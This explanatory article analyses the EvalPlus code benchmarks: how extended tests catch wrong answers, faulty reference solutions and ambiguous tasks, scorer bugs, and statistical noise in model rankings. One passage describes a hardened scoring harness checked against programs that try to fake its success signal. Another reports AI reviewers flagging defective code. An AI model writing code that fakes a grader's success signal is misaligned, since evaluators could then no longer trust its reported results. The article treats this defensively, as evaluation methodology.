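| Suite | Average tests per task | GPT-4's greedy pass@1 | How many of the 20 answers it rejected |
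|---|---|---|---|
| Base tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Chosen to catch mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Chosen to catch other models' wrong answers | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

Passing tests that execute every branch is weak evidence that code is correct. The suite chosen for branch coverage runs every part of the code that the full suite runs, yet it failed to reject 16 of the 20 wrong answers. The number of tests can't explain this, because the suite chosen to catch mutants is almost the same size and rejected more than twice as many wrong answers.

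Task 58 shows why line coverage is not enough to catch wrong code. ChatGPT's function for that task has no conditions, so any input executes every line, even two empty lists. But the same line can give the right result for one input and the wrong result for another. A test catches the mistake only if the wrong line changes the output for that test's input.

Mutants come closer to this, because a test only catches a mutant if the fault affects the output. But their advantage over branch coverage appeared mainly on two of the 19 models Liu and colleagues tested. The mutant-based suite rejected five more of GPT-4's answers than the coverage-based suite and three more of ChatGPT's, but for each of the other 17 models the two suites differed by at most one answer.

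Other models' wrong answers were by far the best basis for choosing tests. Across all 19 models, the full suite rejected about 105 answers that the base tests had accepted. The coverage-based suites rejected 19 of these, the mutant-based suites 26, and the suites based on other models' wrong answers 95. Language models evidently tend to fail on the same inputs, so a test that catches one model's mistake is likely to catch another's.

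This similarity may not last as models improve. The combined suites missed 6 of the 36 additional failures by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the two strongest models in the comparison, but only about 3 of the 69 by the other models. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with stronger models making mistakes that weaker ones don't. HumanEval+-mini was built from the mistakes of models from 2023 and earlier, so it could miss more of a current model's mistakes.

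The smaller suite also saves less time than its size suggests. EvalPlus reports that it runs at least 23% faster, although it is 47 times smaller. By default, the scoring program stops testing an answer at its first failure, so a wrong answer often needs only a few tests even with the full suite. Scoring one answer per task takes only a few seconds anyway, so there is little reason not to use all the tests for greedy pass@1.

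### What the generator is likely to miss

All the model-written seeds came from ChatGPT in 2023. If those seeds missed an unusual case, only a chance mutation could produce it. The seeds could also favor ChatGPT over other models, because a model that misses a case when writing code may well miss the same case when writing tests. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses the same kind of mutation but starts from the benchmark's own inputs, to avoid a possible bias of this sort. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people who write tests by hand miss cases too.

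Mutation can only partly make up for weak seeds, because it stays close to them. Suppose the pool starts with 40 inputs, every new input is valid, and each input in the pool has the same chance of being the next one altered. A new input is one change further from the starting pool than the input it came from. On average, this raises the mean distance of the whole pool by 1/n, where n is the number of inputs now in the pool. When the pool has grown from 40 to 1,040 inputs, the mean distance is therefore about

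1/41 + 1/42 + … + 1/1,040 ≈ ln(1,040/40) ≈ 3.3 changes

A typical input in the final pool is three or four small changes away from a seed or a base test. A list of five items may gain or lose a few, but it is unlikely to grow to a thousand.

The restriction is even clearer for a function that takes one whole number, since the rules only add or subtract 1. If 1,000 distinct new numbers were spread evenly around 40 well-separated starting values, they would extend only about 12 or 13 units on either side of each. A fault that appears only above a million would go undetected unless a starting value was close to a million. Reusing pieces of earlier inputs can combine distant values in new ways, but it doesn't create values that have never appeared.

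EvalPlus also picks seeds from its pool at random, so a seed that exposes a rare case is no more likely to be altered than one that repeats an ordinary case. Some other testing tools track which parts of a program each input executes and favor inputs that reach new code. Favoring new coverage alone might not improve EvalPlus much, since branch coverage helped little in the comparison above. Favoring inputs on which different models' answers disagree would be closer to what worked there, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

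Finally, the checks depend on the reference solution being correct. If it gives the wrong output for an input, a correct answer fails that test and an answer with the same mistake passes. Adding inputs makes this more likely, because each new input may be the first to trigger a fault in the reference solution. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in more than 10% of HumanEval's original reference solutions, so they rewrote and tested all 164 before using them to check other code.

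## Faulty reference solutions, unclear tasks and correct code marked wrong

Most assertions in the original HumanEval contain the expected output, so a mistake in the reference solution rarely affects a model's score. HumanEval+ takes the expected outputs of its added tests from the reference solution, so a mistake in that solution can make correct answers fail, and each added test increases the risk.

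Suppose a reference solution is wrong on a share w of inputs. A correct program fails if any of k randomly drawn inputs falls in that share, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − w)^k

If w is 2%, a correct program fails 18% of the time with 10 tests, 88% of the time with 105, and almost certainly with 764. Tests that would trigger a rare fault in a model's program are just as good at triggering one in the reference solution, but then the model's correct answer is marked wrong.

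### Eighteen defects in HumanEval

Liu and colleagues checked the original reference solutions by rewriting them and comparing the two versions' outputs on the same inputs. They found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the tasks. Ten were logic errors, five were failures on edge cases such as an empty list or string, and three were inefficient solutions that ran slowly on inputs of reasonable size.

If EvalPlus had kept the original solutions, the 15 that give wrong outputs could have limited even a flawless model to 149 of 164 tasks, or 91%. The three slow solutions would have let slow answers pass, because EvalPlus allows an answer up to four times the reference solution's run time.

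Task 124 is one of the ten with faulty logic. The function has to decide whether a date, written as month-day-year, is valid. Liu and colleagues print two of the original solution's faulty checks on their conference poster. With names for the two lists of months, they look like this:

```python
LONG = [1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12]    # months with 31 days
SHORT = [4, 6, 9, 11]             # months with 30 days

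if month in LONG and day < 1 or day > 31:
    return False
if month in SHORT and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", much as arithmetic puts multiplication before addition. The part after "or" therefore applies to every month, not just the months in the list. Here is what happens with 12-31-1999:

| Check | Part before "or" | Part after "or" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
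| Months with 31 days | December is in the list, but 31 is not below 1: false | 31 is not above 31: false | Continue |
| Months with 30 days | December is not in the list: false | 31 is above 30: true | Reject the date |

The second check rejects the 31st of every month. The original solution also has a third check, for February, with the same mistake: `month == 2 and day < 1 or day > 29`. This check also rejects the 30th of every month, so the function rejects 18 valid dates a year. Brackets fix the mistake, as in `month in SHORT and (day < 1 or day > 30)`.

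None of the base tests exposes the mistake, which isn't surprising, since ten random valid dates would all miss it about 60% of the time. EvalPlus's generator did produce a date that exposes it, 12-31-1999. If the original solution had still supplied the expected outputs, the expected answer for that date would have been False. Every correct function would then have failed, and a function with the same missing brackets could have passed.

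### Repairs after the release of HumanEval+

Comparing two solutions reveals a mistake only if they don't share it, and the new solution can contain mistakes of its own. EvalPlus later corrected its own reference solution for task 140. Its release notes list 19 HumanEval tasks that needed repair between versions 0.1.6 and 0.2.1. Most of the repairs changed input contracts or test inputs, and one changed a prompt. Five tasks needed more than one repair. For task 32, EvalPlus first removed extreme inputs, then changed the contract, and then corrected how the benchmark determines the right answer.

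Repairing a contract can matter as much as repairing a reference solution, because a contract that is too loose can make correct functions fail. A contract can also be too strict, so these 19 tasks are not all cases of correct code failing. The notes don't include the number of answers each repair affected.

Other false rejections came from the scoring program's settings. EvalPlus originally allowed a model's code a minimum of 0.05 seconds per test, or twice the reference solution's run time if that was longer. A correct function that took 0.06 seconds would fail if the reference solution took 0.01. Version 0.1.6 raised the minimum to 0.2 seconds and the multiple to four, to allow for slow computers, and later versions raised the minimum further. EvalPlus also moved its standard setup to Python 3.10, because models sometimes used syntax that older versions couldn't run.

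EvalPlus released version 0.3.1 in October 2024, with further changes to contracts and expected results. It was still the latest packaged release in September 2026.

### How EvalPlus built and revised MBPP+

MBPP needed more cleaning than HumanEval. Some of its descriptions make no sense and some of its tests are broken, so EvalPlus started from the tasks that the Google team had checked by hand (about 427 according to EvalPlus, 426 according to the MBPP paper). EvalPlus checked these again, removed badly formed tasks, and kept 399. It also corrected faulty reference solutions and raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5.

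After two rounds of checking by hand, some of the remaining tasks were still wrong. In April 2024, EvalPlus removed another 21, leaving 378. According to the project's instructions, these tasks had incorrect tests from the original MBPP, and pass@1 should rise by about 4 percentage points on both the base and the extended tests, partly because EvalPlus also improved how it determines correct outputs.

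Removing the tasks could account for most of that increase. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 399 tasks, or about 279, and fails all 21 of the faulty ones. It then solves 279 of the remaining 378, or 74%. Under the same assumption, a model that starts at 40% gains about 2 points. The increase depends on the model, so adding 4 points to every old score would be a poor way to update a ranking.

The revision should raise scores by about the same amount on both sets of tests, so the gap between a model's MBPP and MBPP+ scores should stay roughly unchanged. The revision matters more when comparing scores from different papers, because a model that scores 72% on the old version could easily be as good as another that scores 75% on the new one.

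Version 0.2.0 of the EvalPlus software introduced MBPP+ with 399 tasks, but version 0.2.0 of the MBPP+ dataset came later and has 378. A paper that reports only "EvalPlus v0.2.0" could therefore mean either, so the number of tasks identifies the dataset more reliably.

In June 2024, EvalPlus improved the reference solutions for three more tasks. Task 459 removes uppercase letters from a string, and task 102 converts names such as `snake_case` to camel case. Task 559 asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Its corrected solution starts from the first number, so it gives -1 for [-3, -1, -2]. A common mistake is to start from zero, which gives 0 for that list even though no run of its numbers adds up to 0.

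EvalPlus credits Eval-Arena for these three corrections. Eval-Arena compares thousands of pairs of models on various benchmarks and lists the tasks on which better models tend to do worse. It measures this with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is negative if two rankings mostly disagree. A faulty reference solution can cause this. For example, the three strongest of six models might fail with correct answers, while the three weakest pass by repeating the reference solution's mistake.

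Eval-Arena also lists tasks that no model solves. Neither list proves that a task is faulty, since some tasks are hard and a few negative correlations will occur by chance among hundreds of tasks. But the lists narrow down which tasks a person should read again, using results researchers already have. They would miss a faulty task that strong and weak models pass equally often.

### A task that contradicts its own test

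Faults remain in the version with 378 tasks. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) left out HumanEval task 32 and MBPP task 590 because their reference solutions failed their own extended tests in its setup. The solutions' logic may be wrong, but EvalPlus's own scoring program gets the expected outputs by running the reference solution, so the failures could also come from how another program stores or compares decimal numbers.

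For task 590, however, there is a separate problem. The description asks for a function that converts polar coordinates to rectangular ones. Polar coordinates give a point's distance from the origin and its angle, while rectangular coordinates give its horizontal and vertical position. The online record *Mbpp/590* contains the prompt, the reference solution and answers from more than 30 models. The reference solution, with clearer variable names, is:

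```python
def polar_rect(x, y):
    first = cmath.polar(complex(x, y))
    second = cmath.rect(2, cmath.pi)
    return (first, second)
```

The third line of this function converts the polar coordinates 2 and π whatever the input, so it always gives -2, apart from a tiny rounding error. The second line uses the input but performs the opposite conversion, from rectangular to polar. For the inputs 3 and 4, the function returns a distance of 5 and an angle of about 0.93, followed by -2. The correct result for a distance of 3 and an angle of 4 radians is the point (-1.96, -2.27).

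Code Llama 34B's recorded answer is a single line, `return cmath.rect(r, theta)`. It performs the described conversion but fails both the base and the extended tests. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B also fail.

Whether these are false rejections is debatable, because the prompt includes an assertion with the expected output for the inputs 3 and 4. A model could infer from this example that the first part of the output is the reverse conversion, but not whether the -2 is a constant or depends on the input. A programmer given this task would probably ask whether the description or the example was wrong, but the model has no way to ask.

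More tests can't repair the task, because the expected outputs all come from the same reference solution. EvalPlus added about a hundred inputs, including some with a negative distance and some that use True and False as numbers. But the models above already fail the base tests, so the task lowers their scores on both MBPP and MBPP+ and doesn't contribute to the difference between them.

### Descriptions that leave the answer open

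More often, a description leaves out something the tests require rather than contradicting them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a docstring that doesn't specify whether a function must handle only positive whole numbers, or how it should handle errors. Unless someone notices the gap and writes a contract, whatever the reference solution does counts as correct.

The base tests often don't cover cases that the task description leaves open, so the ambiguity only begins to matter when EvalPlus adds inputs. An answer that passes the base tests but fails the extended ones may contain a mistake, or it may handle one of these cases differently from the reference solution.

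Dong's study, which is mainly about how well AI reviewers find faults in code, gives some evidence that unclear tasks are not a rare cause of failures on the extended tests. For 56 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least one program that passed the base tests but failed the extended ones. Those 56 included eleven of the twelve MBPP tasks that other researchers had already named as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The first three groups of AI reviewers all missed 57 of the failing programs, and two AI models judged that for 44 of these the task description didn't settle the expected output.

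The overlap with the earlier list is better evidence than the ratings, because other people made that list for a different purpose. No human rated the 57 programs, and one of the AI raters had helped design the study. Programs that every reviewer missed are also an unusual sample, since a reviewer can hardly find a violation of a requirement the description omits. The 44 cases therefore don't mean that three quarters of the answers EvalPlus rejects are reasonable.

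### When the prompt omits the function's name

A prompt can also omit the function's name. MBPP's assertions call each function by a particular name, but its one-sentence task descriptions don't include it. For the task of deleting a character's first and last occurrence, a model given only the description would have to guess `remove_Occ`. If it chooses `remove_first_last` instead, Python can't find `remove_Occ`, and the solution fails even if its logic is correct.

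*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) measured how much it can matter when a prompt leaves out the function's name. The study repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on all 164 HumanEval tasks and 257 MBPP tasks, with 128 answers per task. The MBPP prompts did not name the function. In a separate run, Fetanat added the name to each MBPP prompt and generated 128 new answers per task with the original version of the model.

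| MBPP prompts | Pass@128 | Tasks with at least one passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the function's name | 12.45% | 32 of 257 |
| With the function's name | 79.38% | 204 of 257 |

The two runs used different answers, but chance differences between samples could hardly explain 172 additional tasks. These figures come from MBPP's base tests, not the extended ones. They don't mean that ordinary MBPP scores are this far off, because the Google team's prompts included all three assertions, which contain the function name.

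The missing names also distort comparisons with other ways of judging code. Fetanat had a larger model judge whether the original version's answers were correct. It approved at least one answer for 97.15% of the 421 tasks, while at least one answer passed the tests for only 44.18%, or 186 tasks. Much of this 53-point gap, which makes the AI judge look far too lenient, comes from the missing names. Of the 186 tasks, 154 were from HumanEval and only 32 from MBPP. Replacing the 32 with the 204 from the run that supplied the names gives 358 tasks, or 85%, which shrinks the gap to about 12 points. Fetanat warns readers to keep the naming problem in mind when interpreting the gap.

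EvalPlus's prompt for task 590 avoids this problem by following the description with the assertion for the inputs 3 and 4, which shows that the function must be called `polar_rect` and take two arguments. If the other MBPP+ prompts follow this format, a missing name shouldn't cause failures there. This format also leaves out the other two base tests, so it reveals less than the Google team's prompts did. But someone who writes their own prompts from the MBPP descriptions alone can easily reintroduce the problem.

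### Errors in the scoring program

The scoring program can give the wrong result even if the task, the tests and the reference solution are all correct. Fetanat found both correct code that was marked wrong and wrong code that passed. An earlier version of the study's scoring program could define HumanEval's test function without calling it, in which case no tests ran and the program recorded a pass.

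A later version of the scoring program couldn't process the assertions of eleven HumanEval tasks and gave every answer to them a score of zero. With this version, the original Qwen model solved 175 tasks at least once in 128 answers. With the final version, it solved 186, eleven more, and the MBPP results didn't change. Apparently the model could solve all eleven tasks that the program had marked as failures.

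The versions also had a smaller difference in how they compared tuples and lists. The later version treated a tuple and a list with the same contents as equal, while the benchmark's own assertions do not. Whether a function that returns (1, 2) instead of [1, 2] is correct depends on the task's requirements, but the scoring program determines whether each answer is marked correct.

Fetanat calls the final version of the scoring program "hardened". It runs the benchmark's own test code and accepts an answer only if it receives an explicit success signal after the tests finish. A program that stops early without an error therefore fails, though many scoring programs would pass it because there was no error. Before it runs the model's code, the scoring program also secures the function that writes the result, so the code is less likely to interfere with that function.

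To check this setup, Fetanat scored programs whose correct verdict was already known. All 421 reference solutions passed. Programs that returned nothing, stopped before the tests had finished or tried to fake the success signal failed. These controls test whether the setup marks correct code wrong or wrong code correct. Fetanat cautions that the safeguards are not a security barrier against code written to defeat them.

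Running every reference solution through the scoring program takes little effort and would expose problems such as the eleven tasks that always scored zero. Tasks 32 and 590 failed this check in Dong's setup. But passing it doesn't show that a reference solution is correct. HumanEval's original solution to task 124 passes every base test but wrongly rejects December 31.

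## How much the extra tests lower scores and change rankings

In the final version of their paper, from October 2023, Liu and colleagues scored 26 language models on HumanEval with both the base and the extended tests. The table shows greedy pass@1 for the four strongest, with the number of tasks solved in brackets. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama are open 34-billion-parameter models built on Meta's CodeLlama.

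| Model | Base tests | Extended tests | Tasks lost | Share of passing answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% (145) | 76.2% (125) | 20 | 13.8% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% (120) | 63.4% (104) | 16 | 13.3% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% (120) | 64.6% (106) | 14 | 11.7% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% (117) | 67.1% (110) | 7 | 6.0% |

All 26 models are now long out of date. Converting their scores into tasks in the same way gives 1,285 answers that passed the base tests, and 172 of these (13%) failed the extended ones. Some of the 172 may be correct code that was wrongly rejected, so 13% isn't exactly the share of wrong code.

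InCoder-6.7B, a much weaker open model, lost the largest share of its passing answers, at 23% (6 of 26). This doesn't fit a later claim that a third of all passing solutions failed the extra tests.

EvalPlus suggests that a smaller drop is a sign that a model writes more rigorous code. This can mislead for weak models. StableLM lost none of its passing answers, but it had only four. GPT-4 lost more tasks than any other model, partly because it had solved the most. The share of passing answers lost is a fairer measure, but it is based on small numbers. Phind-CodeLlama's share is less than half of ChatGPT's, but they lost only 7 and 16 answers, so the difference could still be chance.

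Liu and colleagues also plotted each task's average pass rate across all the models' answers. The extended tests caught wrong answers that the original tests had missed at every level of difficulty. The easiest tasks were adding two numbers and returning the length of a string, which are also easy to test by hand. The hardest required code that combines several conditions, handles negative numbers when checking for primes, computes a less familiar sequence, or finds the nth prime Fibonacci number without taking too long.

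### What the headline percentages mean

The paper's abstract gives the reduction in pass@k as "up-to 19.3-28.9%". These are relative drops, so a fall of 5 percentage points from 20% to 15% counts as 25%. Each figure is the largest drop for any model at one value of k, not the typical drop.

Most of the maximum drops stated in the paper don't match its own table of results. The last two columns below come from recomputing the largest drop from that table. "Sampled pass@1" is the estimate from 200 random answers per task.

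| Measure | Largest drop stated in the text | Largest drop in the table | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pass@1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | InCoder-6.7B |
| Sampled pass@1 | 19.3% | 21.0% | InCoder-1.3B |
| Pass@10 | 24.9% | 23.7% | GPT-Neo |
| Pass@100 | 28.9% | 24.7% | StableLM |

Rounding can't explain the differences. The text also gives relative drops of 13.1% for GPT-4 and 12.6% for ChatGPT, while the table implies 13.8% and about 13.3%. The text's figures would both be right if each model had passed one more task on the extended tests. That would raise GPT-4's score to 76.8%, the score in EvalPlus's example run. These figures may therefore come from another run or another version of the tests, though Liu and colleagues don't mention one.

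An earlier version of the paper, which covers 19 models, reports average drops of 13.6% to 15.3%, depending on k, instead of maximum drops. In the final table, the average drop is between 12% and 13% for every measure. This average summarizes the 2023 results better than "up to 28.9%", which is larger than any drop in the table.

The largest drops are all in weak models, and their drops often grow with k. StableLM's relative drop rises from 4% for pass@1 to 25% for pass@100, while ChatGPT's falls from 10% to 3%. Given 100 attempts at a task, a strong model usually writes at least one correct program, so the task still counts as solved after the extra tests reject the wrong ones. A weak model may have only one or two programs that passed the original tests, and if the extra tests reject those, the task no longer counts as solved.

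### Did the extra tests correct the ranking?

Liu and colleagues argue that insufficient tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Their main example is that WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama both beat ChatGPT on the extended tests but not on the base tests. WizardCoder goes from a tie with ChatGPT to solving two more tasks, and Phind goes from solving three fewer to solving six more.

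Most of the ranking stays the same. The 26 models form 325 pairs, and by greedy pass@1 only five of those pairs reverse their order:

- Phind-CodeLlama overtakes ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama.
- SantaCoder overtakes InCoder-6.7B.
- Vicuna-7B overtakes InCoder-1.3B and GPT-J.

Apart from Phind's, each of the new leads is a single task.

Sampled pass@1 is a useful check, because it uses 200 answers per task instead of one:

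| Model | Base tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| ChatGPT | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 61.6% | 54.5% |

With 200 answers per task, Phind, ChatGPT and WizardCoder rank in that order on both suites, and WizardCoder is about 8 points behind ChatGPT on each. SantaCoder is also ahead of InCoder-6.7B on the base tests, and Vicuna-7B is ahead of InCoder-1.3B. So for four of the five reversed pairs, the base tests give the same order as the extended tests. The apparent correction seems to have more to do with relying on a single answer per task than with weak tests. Sampled pass@1 also reverses a few pairs, but only between models that score below 20%.

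The sampled scores aren't a perfectly fair comparison either. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and low temperatures usually work best when only one answer counts. Liu and colleagues ran the open models at four temperatures and reported the best result, which for Phind and WizardCoder came from the lowest, 0.2. To save time and money, they sampled ChatGPT only at 0.8, so its score may be too low. This casts some doubt on Phind's lead over ChatGPT, but a higher ChatGPT score would only widen its lead over WizardCoder.

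Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowers WizardCoder's score more than adding the extra tests does. On the base tests, it scores 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling, a difference of 11.6 points. The extra tests lower its greedy score by 8.6 points.

### Noise in a score from 164 tasks

A benchmark score would change if someone replaced its tasks with similar ones. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. For a share p of n tasks solved, it is

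√(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPT-4's base score of 88.4% has a standard error of √(0.884 × 0.116 / 164), or 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 83% to 93%.

GPT-4's scores of 88.4% on the base tests and 76.2% with the added tests come from the same 164 answers, so random variation between sets of answers cannot explain the drop. Twenty answers passed the base tests but failed at least one added test. Running the tests again would reject the same 20, except possibly for answers close to the time limit. The share of answers that the extra tests would reject on other tasks is uncertain. Losing 20 of 145 passing answers is consistent with an underlying rate of 9% to 20%.

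Comparing two models is different, since each writes its own answers. Both attempt the same tasks, though, so the comparison can go task by task. McNemar's test does this, as Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. It ignores the tasks that both models pass or both fail. If b is the number of tasks that only the first model passes and c the number that only the second passes, the test computes

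(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, which means that equally good models would differ this much less than 5% of the time. WizardCoder's two-task lead over ChatGPT can't be significant. Even if WizardCoder solved every task ChatGPT did and two more, the result would be only 4/2 = 2. Phind's six-task lead would be significant only if the two models disagreed on at most eight tasks. Phind failed 54 tasks and ChatGPT failed 60, so they would have had to fail almost all the same tasks.

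Eval-Arena's comparisons of pairs of models show how large a lead usually needs to be to count as significant. The table gives the smallest significant difference between two models and the largest difference that was not significant, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Benchmark | Smallest significant difference | Largest non-significant difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Tasks no model solved |
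|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 4.9 points (8) | 9.8 points (16) | 1.12 | 6 |
| HumanEval+ | 6.7 points (11) | 9.8 points (16) | 0.50 | 7 |
| MBPP | 3.7 points (14) | 5.8 points (22) | 1.98 | 9 |
| MBPP+ | 4.2 points (16) | 5.6 points (21) | 1.66 | 36 |

On HumanEval+, leads of fewer than 11 tasks were never significant, and leads of more than 16 always were. For leads of 11 to 16, significance depended on how many tasks only one of the two models solved. Phind's lead of six tasks was not significant.

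The signal-to-noise ratio compares the change in score from doubling a model's size with the noise in that change. On HumanEval+, the typical change is only half as large as the noise, and the ratio is less than half of HumanEval's. By this measure, the extra tests don't make it easier to tell models apart. They check each answer more strictly, but there are still only 164 tasks, which limits how precisely models can be compared.

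*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of tasks from noise due to randomness in a model's answers. For a typical pair of models on HumanEval, it puts the standard error of the difference between their scores at 4 points with one answer per task, so a lead must be about 8 points to be significant. Averaging over many answers per task reduces the standard error to 1 or 2 points and the required lead to between 2 and 4.

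By that standard, Phind's 4.5-point lead over ChatGPT in the sampled scores on the extended tests would be large enough if both had used the same temperatures. WizardCoder trails ChatGPT in the sampled scores, so they don't support its supposed lead.

### Larger drops on MBPP+

An early copy of the EvalPlus leaderboard's data contains scores for MBPP and MBPP+. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only for the older 399-task version, so the table uses 399 as the number of tasks.

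| Model | MBPP | MBPP+ | Tasks lost | Share of passing answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 83.5% | 70.7% | 51 | 15.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 82.5% | 69.7% | 51 | 15.5% |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B | 73.2% | 59.9% | 53 | 18.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 72.9% | 57.9% | 60 | 20.6% |

These models lost 13 to 15 percentage points, and their order didn't change. The table is also relevant to the dispute about WizardCoder, because it gives no sign that stronger tests favor that model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind ChatGPT, leads WizardCoder by 37 tasks on MBPP and 39 on MBPP+. Both leads are far larger than any that Eval-Arena found to be non-significant. But this GPT model is newer than the one Liu and colleagues tested, so the table doesn't settle whether WizardCoder or ChatGPT was better at the time.

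Some of the drop on MBPP+ may not be due to wrong code. Eval-Arena counted the tasks that no model solved and found 9 of MBPP's 378 with the base tests and 36 with the extended tests. If it used the same models for both, then on 27 tasks at least one model passed the base tests but none passed the extended ones. HumanEval has only one such task.

These 27 tasks may be hard or unclearly described. A model that passes the base tests on all 27 loses 7 points on MBPP+ from these tasks alone, about half of a typical drop.

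### A 2025 model on the same tests

Dong's November 2026 audit shows how many of a more recent model's answers the extra tests reject. In each of two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, wrote one answer to each of 540 HumanEval and MBPP tasks. The prompts included the base tests. Dong calls an answer "defective" if it passes the base tests but fails the extended ones, and "correct" if it passes both.

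| Result | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the base tests | 29 | 31 |
| Passed the base tests but failed the extended tests ("defective") | 56 | 54 |
| Passed all tests ("correct") | 455 | 455 |
| Base score | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Extended score | 84.3% | 84.3% |

About 10% of all answers were defective in this sense. The extended tests rejected 11% of the answers that passed the base tests. That is only slightly lower than the 13% for 2023 models on HumanEval, even though Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the base tests on very few tasks. The comparison is loose because the older models didn't see the base tests and Dong's figures combine HumanEval with MBPP.

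The defective answers also differ from ordinary wrong answers because the prompt included the base tests. A model can correct any misunderstanding those tests reveal, so the remaining failures concern cases they don't cover. Seven of the 110 defective programs failed because they never finished running. For 68 of the 110, two AI raters agreed that the task description doesn't determine the output the tests expect. If all those ratings were right, only 42 of the 1,020 answers that passed the base tests, or about 4%, would be clearly wrong. Because the ratings could be wrong, the true figure could be between 4% and 11%, or slightly outside that range.

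Dong had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read each program with its task and base tests and decide whether to block it. A single reading blocked 11% of the defective programs on average. With eight readings, at least one blocked 30% of the defective programs, but also 16% of a sample of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three different sets of models blocked 48% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. Finding the defective programs by running the extra tests takes far less computation than having a model read the code many times.

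### Comparing scores from different sources

For most models released in 2026, extended scores are easier to find than the size of the drop from the base score. LLM Reference's *HumanEval+* page collects extended scores, many from the developers' own reports, but doesn't list the matching base scores. It gives 92.7% for Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, 88.3% for OVHcloud's Olala-v1.0-mini and 82.3% for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. A high extended score limits how much the extra tests can have lowered the score. Kolibri-1, for instance, can have lost at most 7.3 points, which would require a base score of 100%.

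Rankings based on such lists can be unreliable because developers test their models differently. Olala scores 6 points higher than ERNIE on HumanEval+ but 6.4 points lower on LLM Reference's MBPP+ page (75.1% against 81.5%). OVHcloud ran Olala with a high level of reasoning and averaged five answers per task. Baidu tested a base version of ERNIE, which had no further training to follow instructions, and put one worked example in the HumanEval+ prompt. Because of these differences, neither comparison shows which model writes better code.

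The official leaderboard has a similar problem. According to its notes, EvalPlus ranks models by greedy pass@1 but tests some in a chat format and has others complete the code directly. It marks the chat models with a symbol so readers can tell them apart. The notes also list MBPP+ version 0.2.0 with 399 tasks, which is the other version's count.

The wording of a prompt alone can change a score as much as the extra tests do. Jadhav and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 27 variants of each HumanEval+ prompt, which differed in the required output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. When the prompt asked GPT-4o mini for JSON (a structured text format), told it that it was an expert and stressed that the task was important, the model scored 12.2 points lower than the three separate effects would predict. That difference equals 20 tasks, the same number by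 which the extended tests lowered GPT-4's score in 2023. It was the largest effect among dozens of combinations, so chance probably contributed, but several GPT-4o results showed an effect in the same direction.

Extracting the code from an answer can cause even larger errors. Models that put code inside JSON sometimes wrote line breaks in a form that Python couldn't run. Jadhav and colleagues report that pass rates fell almost to zero unless their software corrected the line breaks.

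LLM Reference also lists IBM's results for its Granite 4.1 base models. On HumanEval+, the model with 8 billion parameters scores 62.8% and the one with 30 billion scores 62.2%, a difference of one task, which is too small to matter. On MBPP+, the 8-billion model scores 54.0% and the 3-billion model scores 68.3%, a difference of 54 tasks, which is too large to be noise. On HumanEval+, however, the 8-billion model beats the 3-billion model by 14 tasks. A mismatch between the prompt and the format the model expected seems a more likely cause than worse programming, but finding out would require reading the rejected answers.

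## Incorrect code that the extended suites still accept

The drop from a model's base score to its extended score measures how many wrong answers the extra tests caught, but doesn't show how many passed both sets of tests. Some of the faulty programs that Kiele and colleagues collected passed both, but models deliberately wrote those programs to be wrong.

Dong provides limited evidence about code that a model wrote while trying to solve the tasks. AI reviewers had objected to 20 of Claude Haiku 4.5's programs that passed all the extended tests. Dong ran the programs and the reference solutions on the inputs from these objections. Nine programs gave the same outputs as the reference solution, two gave different outputs, and the objections to the other nine contained no valid input. So at least two programs differ from the reference solution on inputs that the extended tests leave out. The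 sample is too small and selective to show how common this is, and a difference isn't always a mistake, since the task description may not specify the correct output for that input.

### Faults that more tests can miss

Some faults appear only on inputs far from anything the generator produced. This function should recognize prime numbers, but it never tries a divisor above 99:

```python
def is_prime(n):
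    if n < 2:
        return False
    return all(n % d != 0 or n == d for d in range(2, 100))
```

The function is right for every number up to 10,200. Its first mistake is 10,201, which is 101 × 101 and has no divisor between 1 and 101. It gets only 93 of the 9,800 numbers from 10,201 to 20,000 wrong. EvalPlus's generator would probably generate one of these failing inputs only if a seed or a base test was already close to it.

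An input contract can hide a fault by excluding the input that triggers it. Suppose a task asks for the factorial of any whole number that isn't negative, but someone wrote the contract as `n > 0`:

```python
def factorial(n):
    result = n
    for i in range(2, n):
        result = result * i
    return result
```

The factorial of 0 is 1, but this function returns 0. It is correct for every positive number, and EvalPlus would discard 0 as an invalid input, so its tests would miss the error. If the task had asked only about positive numbers, the function would be correct.

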